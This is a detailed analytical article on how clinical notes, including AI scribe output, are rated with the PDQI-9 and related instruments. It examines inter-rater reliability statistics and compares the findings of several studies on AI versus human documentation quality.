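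Of the three studies, only the Veterans Affairs study also includes quality ratings for the same notes. Michael Weiner and colleagues filmed 49 real visits with 11 primary care clinicians at five clinics and had the conversations transcribed. Two researchers then compared each note with its transcript and scored the note from 1 to 5 on seven of the nine PDQI-9 items.

Nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that the researchers expected to find in the transcript but could not. Notes accurately reflected the issues patients raised in 31 of the 49 visits, and the issues clinicians raised in only 21. These figures count whole notes, and the study does not report what share of individual findings were confirmed or how many were invented.

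The ratings were nevertheless good. Michael Weiner and colleagues report these averages:

| Item | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Internally consistent | 4.6 |
| Comprehensible | 4.5 |
| Succinct | 4.5 |
| Organized | 4.2 |
| Synthesized | 4.1 |
| Accurate | 4.0 |
| Thorough | 3.7 |

The study shows that a set of notes can average 4 out of 5 for accuracy even when nearly half of them contain something that raters with the transcript could not verify. Raters with only the note would have had even less reason to mark it down. The study does not show whether the highly rated notes were also the accurate ones, because it reports averages over all the notes and does not compare each note's rating with its number of unsupported statements.

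The order of the scores is also suggestive, because the three highest are for qualities that a reader can judge from the page and the two lowest are for those that require knowledge of the visit to judge. The score for synthesis looks too high, since only one of the 49 notes gave the status or severity of every problem it assessed.

The researchers filmed the visits but checked the notes against transcripts, so if a clinician silently listened to a patient's lungs and wrote down the result, it would have counted as unverifiable. They name templates as a likely cause of the unsupported content, which is plausible, but they did not trace which sentences came from a template, and Berdahl and colleagues could not do so either.

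### What a recording can and cannot show

In all of these studies, the evidence against a note came from outside it. Yadav and colleagues needed to know that the patient had lost a leg, and the others needed a witness or a recording. The words "lungs clear" can appear in a note whether or not anyone listened, so neither a person nor a program can tell from the examination section alone whether anyone did the examination.

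An audio recording is enough to check most of the patient's history. If nobody on the recording asks about chest pain or mentions it, "denies chest pain" did not come from that conversation. It may have come from a nurse or a questionnaire, so the next step is to ask the clinician. AHRQ PSNet's *Questionable hospital chart documentation practices by physicians* (2011) summarizes a survey in which more than half of physicians admitted to practices such as recording information they had not personally obtained. Some of that information was probably true and came from a colleague.

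Checking a recorded examination requires pictures as well as sound. Berdahl and Schriger (2020), in *Study design and ethical considerations related to using direct observation*, ruled out audio alone for this reason. They also decided against video because it would have needed at least two camera angles and might have put off patients with embarrassing conditions. The licensing examiners do have video, but they sometimes cannot tell whether an entry is false, because a question was inaudible or the camera angle was poor. *Lost in transcription*, a study of 135 surgical ward rounds, used a small camera that was visible but out of the way, though its researchers also transcribed the discussion and compared the transcript with the notes.

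Even a perfect video would show only that the doctor put a stethoscope to the chest, not what the doctor heard or whether "clear" was the right word for it. Yadav and colleagues' method can prove a finding wrong, but when the finding is right, it cannot show whether the doctor examined the patient or took the diagnosis from the chart.

Such evidence has also been difficult to collect. Berdahl and Schriger needed a dozen observers and nearly two years, and had to deceive their colleagues. Three of the twelve doctors withdrew their data when they learned the study's real purpose, and a mentor had warned that the project was "career suicide".

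When an AI scribe writes the note, an evaluator who can obtain the audio already has much of this evidence. The audio is most decisive when an examination was impossible, as with the commercial scribes that put examination findings into notes of telephone calls. It is weaker evidence for an ordinary visit, because a doctor may examine a patient without speaking, and a doctor who says "lungs clear" aloud supports the note even if they never used a stethoscope.

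## The PDQI-9 and PDSQI-9 rating instruments

Hospitals seldom have recordings of consultations, so in most reviews of note quality a clinician reads the note and fills in a form. The best-known form is the PDQI-9, which began in 2008 as a list of 22 items, four of them about brevity, and was cut to nine in 2012. It was designed for notes written by doctors, but evaluators now use it for AI-written notes as well. In its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, the Coalition for Health AI, an American alliance of health systems and technology companies, recommends the form for collecting people's opinions of AI discharge summaries.

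### Nine items and what a rater needs to score them

Raters score each item from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), for a total between 9 and 45. The form describes what an ideal note looks like on each item. The last column of the table is not part of the form.

| Item | The ideal note | What a rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Organized | Has a structure that helps the reader follow the patient's clinical course | The note |
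| Comprehensible | Is clear, with nothing ambiguous or hard to understand | The note |
| Succinct | Is brief and to the point, without redundancy | The note, and earlier notes to spot copying |
| Internally consistent | Has no part that ignores or contradicts another | The note |
| Accurate | Is true and free of incorrect information | The source |
| Thorough | Covers every issue of importance to the patient | The source |
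| Up-to-date | Contains the latest test results and recommendations | The rest of the record |
| Useful | Is extremely relevant, with valuable information or analysis | Partly the source |
| Synthesized | Reflects the author's understanding of the patient and ability to plan care | Partly the source |

A careful reader can score the first four items from the note alone, except where text was copied from an earlier note. Scoring "accurate", "thorough" and "up-to-date" requires something to compare the note with. A reader who has only the note can't tell that "No known allergies" in note D is false, or that the ibuprofen has been left out. Even a recording of the visit is not enough to score "up-to-date". Michael Weiner and colleagues dropped that item from their Veterans Affairs study because they had not collected the patients' other recent notes.

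They also dropped "useful" because they could not settle what "extremely relevant" should mean in practice. This is hard partly because a note has many readers, and a billing clerk and a ward nurse want different things from it. Even for one reader, a rater cannot establish that a note is useful from its text alone, because a specific note that looks relevant may be wrong. The text can be enough to show that a note is useless. For example, a rater can see without a recording that "History taken" helps nobody.

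"Synthesized" has the same limit, because a rater can see whether a note gives a diagnosis with reasons but must know the case to judge whether the reasons are good. The item also covers the author's understanding, which an AI-written note may not show. If a doctor writes that chest tightness on stairs, relief with rest and a father's early heart attack together suggest angina, the sentence is good evidence that the doctor understood the case. The same sentence from an AI scribe may only repeat what the doctor said aloud, or be what a language model would usually write about such a patient.

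In the Norwegian study *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, Engan, Landstad and colleagues (2026) therefore reworded the item to ask about the rater's own understanding of the patient, which is closer to what a note is for. But their raters were the clinicians who had used the scribe in their own consultations, so they understood the patient before they read the draft. Ratings from a colleague who had never met the patient would be a better test.

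### How note B would score

Note B, the telephone note made up of "History taken" and five similar phrases, would score well on the first four items. It follows the usual order of a consultation, every phrase is clear, it is very short, and it does not contradict itself. A rater could reasonably give it 5 on all four, though a strict one might take a point off "organized" because the note describes no clinical course for the structure to clarify.

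A rater who had listened to the call would have to give note B another 5 for accuracy, since all six of its claims are true. The note deserves a 1 each for "thorough", "useful" and "synthesized". "Up-to-date" is hard to score for a note with no results in it, so suppose the rater picks 3. The total is 31 out of 45. In one study of real diabetes consultations, average totals were about 30. Raters in different studies use the scale differently, so the comparison doesn't show that note B is better than a typical diabetes note. But a 31 would not look odd in a table of results.

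Note D, which is informative but has the allergy wrong, might get 3 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, a total of 43. An error that could kill the patient would then lower the score by two points. Swanson and Gupta (2026) argue in *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* that a wrong dose can likewise fail to show up in the score of a well-organized note. They work for Suki, which sells AI scribes and is developing its own way to measure them, but the arithmetic holds regardless.

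Reporting the items separately would solve much of this. Note B would then score 5s for form and 1s for content, which describes it fairly. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, which presents a different rating form, similarly treats medical content, structure and language as separate components of quality, and the total as a practical summary. But separate scores are only worth reporting if different raters would give roughly the same ones.

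### A validation on nine notes

Stetson and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)*, tested the form on three admission notes, three progress notes and three discharge summaries. Seven directors or assistant directors of training programs served as the gold standard raters, and 24 attending physicians and chief residents made up a second group. The raters filled in the nine items for each note and also gave it a single score for their general impression.

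Inter-rater reliability, measured as an *intraclass correlation*, was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.91. This statistic is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the notes, rather than from some raters being stricter than others or seeing a note differently. The PDQI-9 totals also clearly separated the note with the best general impression from the one with the worst.

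This is a small basis for a form that health systems now apply to AI. According to Swanson and Gupta, the nine notes came from only three patients' charts. Stetson and colleagues called for trials in other institutions, specialties and record systems.

They also concluded that evaluators need to supplement the PDQI-9 with tools that measure redundancy. The "Succinct" item mentions redundancy, but a rater who sees only Tuesday's note about the pneumonia patient cannot know that most of its words came from Monday's. Even a rater with the whole chart would have to remember the earlier notes while reading, whereas a program can compare them quickly.

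### Two hundred and twenty emergency notes

Walker and colleagues (2017) used the PDQI-9 at a private hospital in Melbourne to find out whether emergency doctors' notes were as good when a scribe wrote them. *One note in three* (2026), an error count of commercial AI scribes, cites the study as evidence that the PDQI-9 has reliability problems with scribes' notes, but the scribes in the study were medical and pre-medical students, not AI.

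The researchers picked 110 scribed notes at random and matched each with a note the same doctor had written without help. An emergency physician and another experienced colleague, either a nurse or a senior resident, then scored each note independently. Nine raters took part.

The average total scores were almost the same, 38.2 with a scribe and 37.4 without. But the two raters of a note often gave it very different scores. One note got 18 from one rater and 41 from the other. Across all the notes, the correlation between the two raters' totals was 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

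Yet the form's *internal consistency* was 0.93, which is very high. Internal consistency measures whether the nine items rise and fall together, and questionnaire developers often report it as a sign of quality. It can be high even when raters disagree. If one rater gives every note 3s on all nine items and another gives every note 5s, the items are perfectly correlated, although the scores contain no information about the notes. Something like this seems to have happened in Melbourne. Based on the published test statistics, the identity of the rater accounted for about 46% of the variation in total scores.

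The researchers also chose four notes as examples of good and poor quality and had all nine raters score them. The average scores of the four notes did not differ significantly, and on one note no two raters gave the same total. The lack of a significant difference is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test treated differences in strictness between raters as noise. Every rater scored all four notes, so the researchers could instead have compared each rater's scores for the good and poor notes, which might have revealed a difference.

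One rater said it was impossible to judge accuracy without having been at the consultation, and gave every note a 4 for accuracy. In an average, these scores look the same as those of a rater who had found the notes quite accurate. The other raters were not at the consultations either, so they presumably scored accuracy by how plausible each note seemed, and language models produce plausible notes more easily than accurate ones.

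The raters' written comments were more informative than their scores. Missing medical history, medications or allergies made up 25% of the omissions they described in the doctors' own notes and 4% in the scribed ones. Scribed notes more often lacked test results or the outcome of a procedure, perhaps because the results had not come back when the scribe finished. The two kinds of note had different gaps, which their nearly identical total scores did not show.

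### Whether the raters or the form were at fault

Walker and colleagues concluded that the PDQI-9 should not be used for emergency notes, but they gave reasons why it might have done better under different conditions. Their raters had no training in the form and had not agreed on standards beforehand. They spent two to four minutes on each note and saw only a single consultation, while raters in the 2012 study spent seven to ten minutes and had the patient's full history. The study was also the first of its kind to include nurses, who may want different things from a note.

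These are fair objections. Training would probably bring the strict and generous raters closer together, which alone would remove much of the disagreement. But training may not be enough. Suki's *The broken ruler* (2026) reports that trained physicians who used the PDQI-9 on AI-written notes agreed no more often than they would by chance, although Suki has a commercial reason to want the form replaced.

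*Validating the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument for Intensive Care Unit–Ward Transfer Notes* (Lyons, Rojas and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for the form. In the study, 24 physicians at three American hospitals scored the same 12 transfer notes, which doctors write when a patient moves from intensive care to an ordinary ward. The study excluded "accurate" and "up-to-date" from the start because the raters would not see the charts. With the remaining seven items, inter-rater reliability was 0.89.

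That looks like a flat contradiction of the 0.07 from Melbourne, but the two numbers answer different questions. Lyons and colleagues report the reliability of the *average* of all 24 raters' scores, and averaging cancels out much of the raters' disagreement. If one rater's scores have a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Putting 0.25 in for r and 24 for k gives 0.89, so a single physician's score in this study had a reliability of only about 0.25. The published scores for each note give the same figure. The average totals of the 12 notes ran from 19 to 30 on a scale from 7 to 35, so the physicians as a group could tell the notes apart. But individual physicians' totals ranged from 8 to 33 for the lowest-rated note and from 20 to 35 for the highest-rated note.

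By the same formula, two raters per note would reach a reliability of 0.40, and a hospital would need about 12 to reach 0.80, which few could spare. The 2012 figure of 0.83 may also describe an average across raters, in which case the reliability of a single rater would be lower. For example, a reliability of 0.83 for the mean of seven raters implies about 0.41 for one.

The form may therefore work when a large panel uses it and still be nearly useless when one or two busy colleagues fill it in. A panel can establish that one scribe's notes are better than another's on average, but a hospital that wants to catch an individual empty note before it reaches the record needs a single rater's score to be reliable.

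### How much agreement chance produces

Walker and colleagues also asked raters whether they could manage the patient from the note if the main doctor were absent. This yes-or-no question is good for finding empty text, because note B would clearly fail it. The two raters gave the same answer for 193 of the 220 notes (88%), which looks much better than a correlation of 0.07.

However, 92% of the answers for scribed notes and 93% for the others were yes. Two raters who never read the notes and each said yes at random 92.5% of the time would both say yes to 85.6% of the notes (0.925 × 0.925) and both say no to 0.6% (0.075 × 0.075), so they would agree on about 86%.

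The published percentages also imply roughly how the raters' answers were distributed over the notes:

| The two raters' answers | Notes in the study | Notes expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 190 | 188 |
| One yes, one no | 27 | 31 |
| Both no | 3 | 1 |

The raters agreed on only three or four more notes than expected by chance. *Kappa* is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (88 − 86) / (100 − 86), or about 0.1 (0.12 using the unrounded percentages).

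The raters also answered yes or no on whether a note had any errors or omissions, and they agreed on 55% of the notes. About 42% of the answers were yes, so chance alone would produce agreement on 51%, and kappa is again about 0.1. By this measure, the raters agreed equally poorly on both questions. The gap between 88% and 55% comes almost entirely from how often they said yes.

Lyons and colleagues asked nearly the same question about managing the patient. The share of physicians who said yes ranged from 33% for two of the notes to 100% for the best one. Those shares imply that two physicians picked at random would give the same answer about 69% of the time, compared with 61% by chance, for a kappa of about 0.2. The physicians agreed less often than the raters in Melbourne, but their answers contained more information about the notes, probably because the notes differed more in quality.

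Some statisticians object that kappa understates agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), a study of simulated patients, encountered this "prevalence paradox" when three physicians' preferences leaned heavily one way. Kappa was −0.06 despite substantial agreement, so the researchers also reported Gwet's AC1, which is much less affected by such lopsided answers. For the Melbourne question, AC1 is about 0.86, while kappa is 0.12.

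The choice between the two statistics depends on what the evaluator wants to know. AC1 is reasonable for showing that most notes are good enough, because raters usually gave the same favorable answer. An evaluator looking for empty notes cares about the few unfavorable answers. At least one rater said no to 30 of the notes, but for 27 of those the other rater said yes, so the ratings don't reliably identify bad notes, whichever statistic is used.

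The same problem appears in studies of AI scribes, whose notes are so uniformly fluent that nearly all of them score high on form. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, evaluators gave identical scores for "internally consistent" 87% of the time, but kappa was −0.05.

The evaluators may still have been careful, because if all the notes really are consistent, there are no differences to find. But high agreement on consistent notes can't show that the evaluators would have noticed an inconsistent one. Testing that would require including a few notes with known contradictions.

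### Scoring the parts of a note

The PDQI-9 rates the qualities of a whole note, but a note can also be scored in parts. *QNOTE* (Burke, Hoang and colleagues, 2014) divided an outpatient note into 12 elements and had 16 physicians rate 300 notes on 100 patients with type 2 diabetes. The summed element scores had a reliability of 0.82, while the physicians' agreement on a single score for the whole note was 0.24.

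This comparison favors QNOTE more than it should, because the first number is an intraclass correlation and the second is a form of kappa, which can't be compared directly. It is still believable that raters agree more with QNOTE, since it is easier to agree on whether a plan is clear than on how good a note is, and adding up 12 scores evens out some of the disagreement about each. *The Impact of Structured and Standardized Documentation on Documentation Quality*, which used QNOTE in several hospitals, also gives a practical reason for separate scores, which is that they show a clinician which part of the note to improve.

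QNOTE is better suited to notes like note B. *Comparing audiovisual visit and in-person visit note quality* describes how raters apply it to four of the elements. For example, they ask whether the history has sufficient information and is concise, clear and well organized. "History taken" is concise and clear but not sufficient, and a rater can see that without a recording. The same is true of "Diagnosis considered" and "Investigations arranged". *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* quotes the PDQI-9's developers as saying that they did not design it to establish whether specific components are present. The paper uses the PDQI-9 instead of QNOTE because it fits more kinds of note.

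But raters can only judge whether an element looks "sufficient" to them. If a scribe dropped the ibuprofen from note A, the medication list would still contain ramipril and look complete. A made-up heart examination would raise the score by filling an element that would otherwise be blank. A note can also have every component without showing any reasoning, as Habboush and colleagues observed of trainees' notes. They used QNOTE to teach residents, whose supervisors can ask about their reasoning afterwards, but nobody can ask a scribe about its reasoning.

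### What the PDSQI-9 changed

A record summarizer works from written sources, so a rater can check the summary against them. *Development and validation of the provider documentation summarization quality instrument* (2025) introduces the PDSQI-9 for this purpose, on the grounds that existing forms are often poorly suited to text from language models and lack validation on real-world data.

The PDSQI-9 keeps seven of the PDQI-9's headings and replaces "up-to-date" and "internally consistent" with "cited" and "stigmatizing". Raters judge whether the summary points correctly to the notes behind its claims, under "cited", and whether it contains language that demeans the patient, under "stigmatizing". Citations make the accuracy item much more practical, because a rater with 40 old notes and a summary can go straight to the note that supposedly records the patient's stroke.

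The PDSQI-9 also defines each score, whereas the PDQI-9 labels only the ends of its scale. On "thorough", the score depends on how many relevant facts are missing, and clearly relevant facts count for more than possibly relevant ones. On "synthesized", a summary that only lists facts scores lower than one that groups them sensibly, and a summary gets full marks if it reasons from the facts to an overall clinical picture. These definitions should reduce the differences in strictness that dominated the Melbourne scores, because two raters who feel differently about a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy can still both count one omission.

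For the validation, several language models summarized real patients' notes from a range of specialties, and seven physicians completed 779 evaluations of the summaries. Internal consistency was 0.88 and inter-rater reliability was 0.87. The scores also distinguished high-quality summaries from low-quality ones. Longer summaries scored lower on "succinct" and "organized", as expected if raters were using those items properly, but the correlations were only about −0.2, so length explained very little of the variation in scores.

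A *factor analysis*, which looks for groups of items whose scores move together, found four groups that the developers labeled organization, clarity, accuracy and utility. Together they accounted for 58% of the variation. This supports keeping form and content separate, because one group would probably have been enough if raters had simply liked some summaries and disliked others. The first two groups are mostly about form and the last two about content, so a summary can do well on one pair and badly on the other, and a total score would hide the difference.

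Reliability also varies widely between items. Raters agreed much less on "comprehensible" and "synthesized" than the overall figure of 0.87 suggests. Agreement on "comprehensible" is probably low because language models nearly always write clearly, so raters have almost no differences to distinguish. This matters little, because few evaluators are worried about incomprehensible summaries.

The weakness of "synthesized" is more serious because this is the only item that directly addresses missing synthesis, which counting facts cannot detect. Physicians still disagreed on it even though the meaning of each score was written out. They may have different views on how far a summary should interpret the record. One doctor wants the summary to connect the daily ibuprofen with the suspected angina, while another would rather see both facts and draw the conclusion. The disagreement also affects an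 AI judge that fills in the PDSQI-9, since developers check its scores against physicians' scores, which are too inconsistent on this item to serve as a stable standard.

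## AI scribe notes rated by clinicians

Two recent studies used versions of the PDQI-9 to compare AI scribes' notes with notes that people wrote from the same recordings. Clinicians in one study scored the AI notes well below the human ones, but in the other, the average scores were almost equal and reviewers chose the AI note somewhat more often.

### Eleven scribes on five recorded cases

Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran the first comparison for the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system. They recorded five standardized primary care visits, had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the recordings, and had 30 raters score the notes without knowing which were AI-written (UW Medicine, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). Trained actors played the patients, and each case had three human notes, 11 AI notes and six raters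 (Federal Practitioner).

The raters scored ten items from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 50. Eight came from the PDQI-9, and the other two were "free from hallucination" (made-up content) and "free from bias". Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026) gives the average totals for each case:

| Case | Difficulty in the recording | Human notes | AI notes | Gap |
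|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Loud background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician wore masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, seen by a nurse | None | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy visit | Patient had an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Both had accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The first three gaps are statistically significant. The noisy recording accounts for more than half of the combined gap, and without it the average gap falls from 8.6 points to 4.9. People could evidently make out the conversation, since their notes scored higher on that case than on any other. People also did better than the AI scribes on the heart failure case, which had no added difficulty, so noise doesn't explain the whole gap.

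The AI notes scored lower on all ten items. The largest deficits were 1.23 points for "thorough", 1.06 for "organized" and 1.03 for "useful" (HealthDay, 2026). Reddy and colleagues concluded that the AI notes' weaknesses were broad, but raters who noticed missing facts may instead have formed a low opinion of the whole note and marked it down on every item. The AI notes also scored 0.7 points lower on "free from bias", which background noise in a back pain case would not obviously affect. The item's wording may be partly responsible. *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the ten-item form, in which "free from bias" also requires that the transcript support everything in the note, so raters could penalize invented content twice.

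The human notes were a demanding benchmark because their writers only had to listen and write. Foo and colleagues used a more realistic benchmark, having Australian GPs conduct four simulated consultations and type their own notes while four commercial scribes listened. Three other GPs watched the videos and scored all the notes on the same ten items. The GPs' notes averaged 38 out of 50, against 40 to 45 for the scribes, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Much of the disagreement between the two studies could therefore come from the GPs having to run the consultation while writing their notes.

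Neither study tested notes that a clinician had corrected, which are the notes that should enter the record. At least one earlier study tested edited notes, although a clinical informatics specialist told *Federal Practitioner* that no current research does. In *Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality*, van Buchem, Kant and colleagues (2024) asked Dutch medical students to summarize recorded mock consultations with and without a scribe. On a seven-item form with a maximum of 35, the median score was 25 for unedited AI summaries, 29 for edited ones and 31 for the students' own. Editing closed about two thirds of the gap between the AI summaries and the students' own, but the students were not busy clinicians and the scribe used models that are now old.

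### Ninety-seven visits and one vendor

Palm and colleagues (2025) made the second comparison, in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*. Most of them worked at Suki, the company whose scribe they tested. They took recordings of 97 real visits in five specialties from Suki's database, leaving out any with very poor audio. The scribe wrote one note on each visit, and a physician wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two clinicians from the specialty then scored both notes and could check their accuracy and thoroughness against the recording.

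| Item | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 3.80 | 4.22 | +0.43* |
| Organized | 4.01 | 4.19 | +0.18* |
| Comprehensible | 4.19 | 4.26 | +0.06 |
| Useful | 4.03 | 4.05 | +0.02 |
| Fair | 4.82 | 4.83 | +0.01 |
| Appropriate for specialty | 4.38 | 4.29 | −0.09 |
| Synthesized | 4.22 | 4.09 | −0.14 |
| Accurate | 4.13 | 3.98 | −0.15* |
| Internally consistent | 4.47 | 4.31 | −0.16* |
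| Succinct | 4.40 | 3.72 | −0.67* |

An asterisk marks the differences that Palm and colleagues treated as statistically significant. The human and AI notes had similar overall averages (4.25 and 4.20) but different strengths. The AI notes contained more of the important information, but they were wordier and somewhat less accurate.

Reviewers also reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the human ones. Foo and colleagues found hallucinations in physicians' notes too, because their form counted anything the transcript did not support. Some of these were clinical thinking that nobody had spoken aloud. One GP had written that a patient had a high body mass index when the conversation mentioned only weight. Another note specified a liver function test when the GP had mentioned only blood tests.

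### What the reviewers' preference shows

When Palm and colleagues asked reviewers which note they preferred overall, 47% chose the AI note and 39% the human one. The AI notes had more hallucinations, but the data only weakly support the conclusion that reviewers preferred them for their polish.

The percentages represent 89 choices for the AI note and 74 for the human one. Even if every choice were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The preference also reversed between specialties. The percentages published for each reviewer imply these numbers:

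| Specialty | Preferred the human note | Preferred the AI note |
|---|---|---|
| Obstetrics and gynecology | 26 | 6 |
| Pediatrics | 22 | 16 |
| Cardiology | 10 | 24 |
| General medicine | 8 | 21 |
| Orthopedics | 8 | 22 |

A single physician wrote all the human notes in each specialty. The obstetrician may have written unusually good notes and the orthopedic surgeon poor ones, so the overall preference could have been different if Suki had recruited five other physicians. Reviewers also saw the notes labeled "Model 1" and "Model 2", and the scribe seems to have been Model 1 throughout. A reviewer who liked Model 1's first few notes might have favored its later ones.

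When reviewers preferred the AI note, they may have had good reason. Its largest advantage was thoroughness, which concerns content, and they could check it against the recording. They found it much less succinct, but a cardiologist could reasonably prefer a long note that includes every symptom to a shorter one that omits some.

The totals also don't show that reviewers overlooked hallucinations. Reviewers found none in 69% of the AI notes, so the 89 choices could all have been notes without a flagged hallucination. Palm and colleagues do not report how often a reviewer preferred a note after flagging a hallucination in it, or how serious the hallucination was, which would be more informative. Their result still shows that a system can win an overall preference vote while producing more unsupported statements, so a hospital should not use such a vote as a safety check.

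### How researchers changed the form

Nearly everyone who uses the PDQI-9 on AI notes changes it first. They usually drop "up-to-date", because a scribe that records only one visit has no access to the latest test results. Several teams also dropped "synthesized", the item closest to clinical judgment. Van Buchem and colleagues did so because their students could not answer it in a mock setup. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) considered it inapplicable to summaries of telephone calls about heart attack patients. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* replaced it with an item on accurate translation. Engan and colleagues reworded it, and their version no longer mentions the ability to plan care.

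Each change is defensible for the study that made it, but together they make the form more lenient toward empty text. For example, Note B, the telephone note that consists of "History taken" and five similar phrases, scored 31 out of 45 on the original form in the previous section. It would also get 5 on the new items for hallucination and bias, because it states nothing false or prejudiced.

| Version of the form | Items removed | Items added or reworded | Note B's average out of 5 |
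|---|---|---|---|
| Original PDQI-9 | None | None | 3.4 |
| Engan and colleagues | Up-to-date | "Synthesized" reworded | 3.5 |
| Reddy and colleagues; Foo and colleagues | Up-to-date | Free from hallucination, free from bias | 3.8 |
| van Buchem and colleagues | Up-to-date, synthesized | None | 3.9 |
| Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues | Up-to-date, synthesized | Free from hallucination | 4.0 |

Note B would score 38 out of 50 on the ten-item form, higher than the AI notes' average in four of Reddy and colleagues' five cases. Real raters might let its uselessness lower their scores on other items too. But a rater who scored each item as instructed would have to give it a respectable total.

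The hallucination item can also penalize synthesis. In Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues' study, a language model summarized a call about a patient with cirrhosis and an altered mental state and inferred hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that liver failure can cause. Raters marked this as a hallucination because neither doctor had said it. They also marked the model's judgment, based on vital signs, that a patient's circulation was stable. The raters did not call such inferences wrong, but a summary that listed the facts without connecting them would have scored better. The researchers suggest scoring fabrications and valid inferences separately, which would at least stop raters from treating a sound inference like a fabrication.

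In a Swiss hospital study, *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, Gładysz, Fiumedinisi and colleagues (2026) used three language models instead of human raters to score 48 notes on simulated hand surgery patients. For eight of the ten items, including "accurate" and "thorough", the models saw only the note. For hallucination and bias, they compared the note with one the physician had dictated and corrected, which automatically received full marks.

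The average total was 46.7 out of 50. Accuracy averaged a perfect 5.0 for three of the four ways of producing a note, though the models had nothing to check the notes against. The researchers acknowledge that these scores measure how plausible the notes were. They also report a Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, of −0.43. With three raters, alpha approaches −0.5 when each rater gives every note the same score but that score differs between raters, for example if one model always gave 44, another 47 and the third 50. Almost all the variation therefore came from differences between the scoring models rather than between the notes. The paper nevertheless concludes that AI saved time "without compromising documentation quality", which these scores cannot establish.

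### Agreement on scores that hardly vary

Human raters can also appear to agree while giving scores that contain almost no information about the notes. In the Arabic-English study, two physicians scored each of 55 notes from real consultations. On "free from hallucination", they gave identical scores to 74.5% of the notes and never differed by more than a point, but the reliability coefficient and kappa were both zero.

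Those figures would result if the first evaluator gave all 55 notes a 5 and the second gave 41 notes a 5 and 14 notes a 4. The two would agree on 41 of 55 notes, or 74.5%, and the average score would be 4.87, as the study reports. But because the first evaluator's scores would be the same whatever the notes contained, the agreement would depend only on how often the second evaluator gave a 5. Shuffling the second evaluator's scores among the notes would not change it.

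Across all items, 99% of the ratings were 4 or 5. This is a *ceiling effect*, in which scores cluster at the top of the scale and leave no room to show differences. The researchers argue that it makes reliability coefficients misleadingly low and that percentage agreement is more meaningful. As with the Melbourne ratings, though, such agreement does not help identify the worst notes.

The study also asked evaluators to review a note again and reconcile their scores whenever they differed by two or more points. This is a common way to remove careless mistakes, but it can also remove the most useful ratings, because a rater who notices omissions that others miss lowers the agreement statistics just as a careless rater does. Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues found that the same resident had rated all five of the call summaries on which their raters disagreed most, and had given four of them the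 lower average score. This resident wrote very thorough comments, most often about missing information that could have changed the patient's treatment.

Palm and colleagues reported agreement with a different index, called rWG, which has the same weakness as a simple percentage. It compares the variance between raters' scores for a note with the variance expected if they picked scores at random from the whole scale:

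rWG = 1 − (observed variance / variance of random scores)

If all five scores are equally likely, random scores have a variance of 2. When two raters give the same score, the variance is 0 and rWG is 1. When one gives a 4 and the other a 5, the variance is 0.5 and rWG is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. Palm and colleagues classed anything above 0.7 as high agreement, so two raters who differed by a point on every note would count as being in high agreement.

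Two raters who never read the notes and each tossed a coin to choose between 4 and 5 would match half the time and differ by a point half the time, giving an average rWG of 0.875. Palm and colleagues' averages for the five specialties run from 0.68 in cardiology to 0.88 in orthopedics, so the coin-tossers would do as well as the best pair of specialists. This is because rWG is calculated as if raters who guess would use 1s and 2s as often as 4s and 5s. On the Arabic-English hallucination scores, where reliability was zero, rWG would be about 0.94.

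Palm and colleagues' reviewers consistently found the AI notes more thorough and less succinct, so they were evidently not rating at random. But the agreement index, rWG, would not have revealed it if they had been. Its highest values were for "fair", up to 1.00 in pediatrics, where nearly every note presumably got full marks. Its lowest were in cardiology, where one reviewer graded more harshly than the rest. A harsh grader can still rank notes correctly, so rWG can be low because of a difference that may not matter, and it can be high even when reviewers fail to distinguish good notes from bad ones.

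### Suki's case against the form

*One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* summarizes a white paper in which Nikita Gupta, a machine learning engineer at Suki, argues against using the PDQI-9 to rate AI notes. A year earlier, Palm and colleagues at the same company had called it a validated and practical framework for such notes. Gupta tested the form on 84 paired notes from four specialties and two language models that Suki was considering for release. Reviewers could not agree on what counted as a hallucination, and their accuracy scores were unreliable. Their ratings also shifted depending on which model had written the note. A data-formatting bug at first hid the worst disagreement.

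This seems to contradict Palm and colleagues, who reported an rWG of 0.94 for the yes-or-no question about hallucinations. Both findings could be right if they used the same baseline as for the five-point items, because reviewers who flagged a quarter of the notes at random would then have had an rWG of about 0.9.

Suki has a commercial interest in replacing the form with its own rubric, and for now its case rests on a company white paper. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality* reports that the company planned a larger study for later in 2026. Suki's complaint about disagreement between raters is still credible, because researchers with no stake in its rubric have also found low agreement. The hallucination item in Foo and colleagues' study had a reliability of only 0.30, and the average kappa in Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues'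 study was 0.19.

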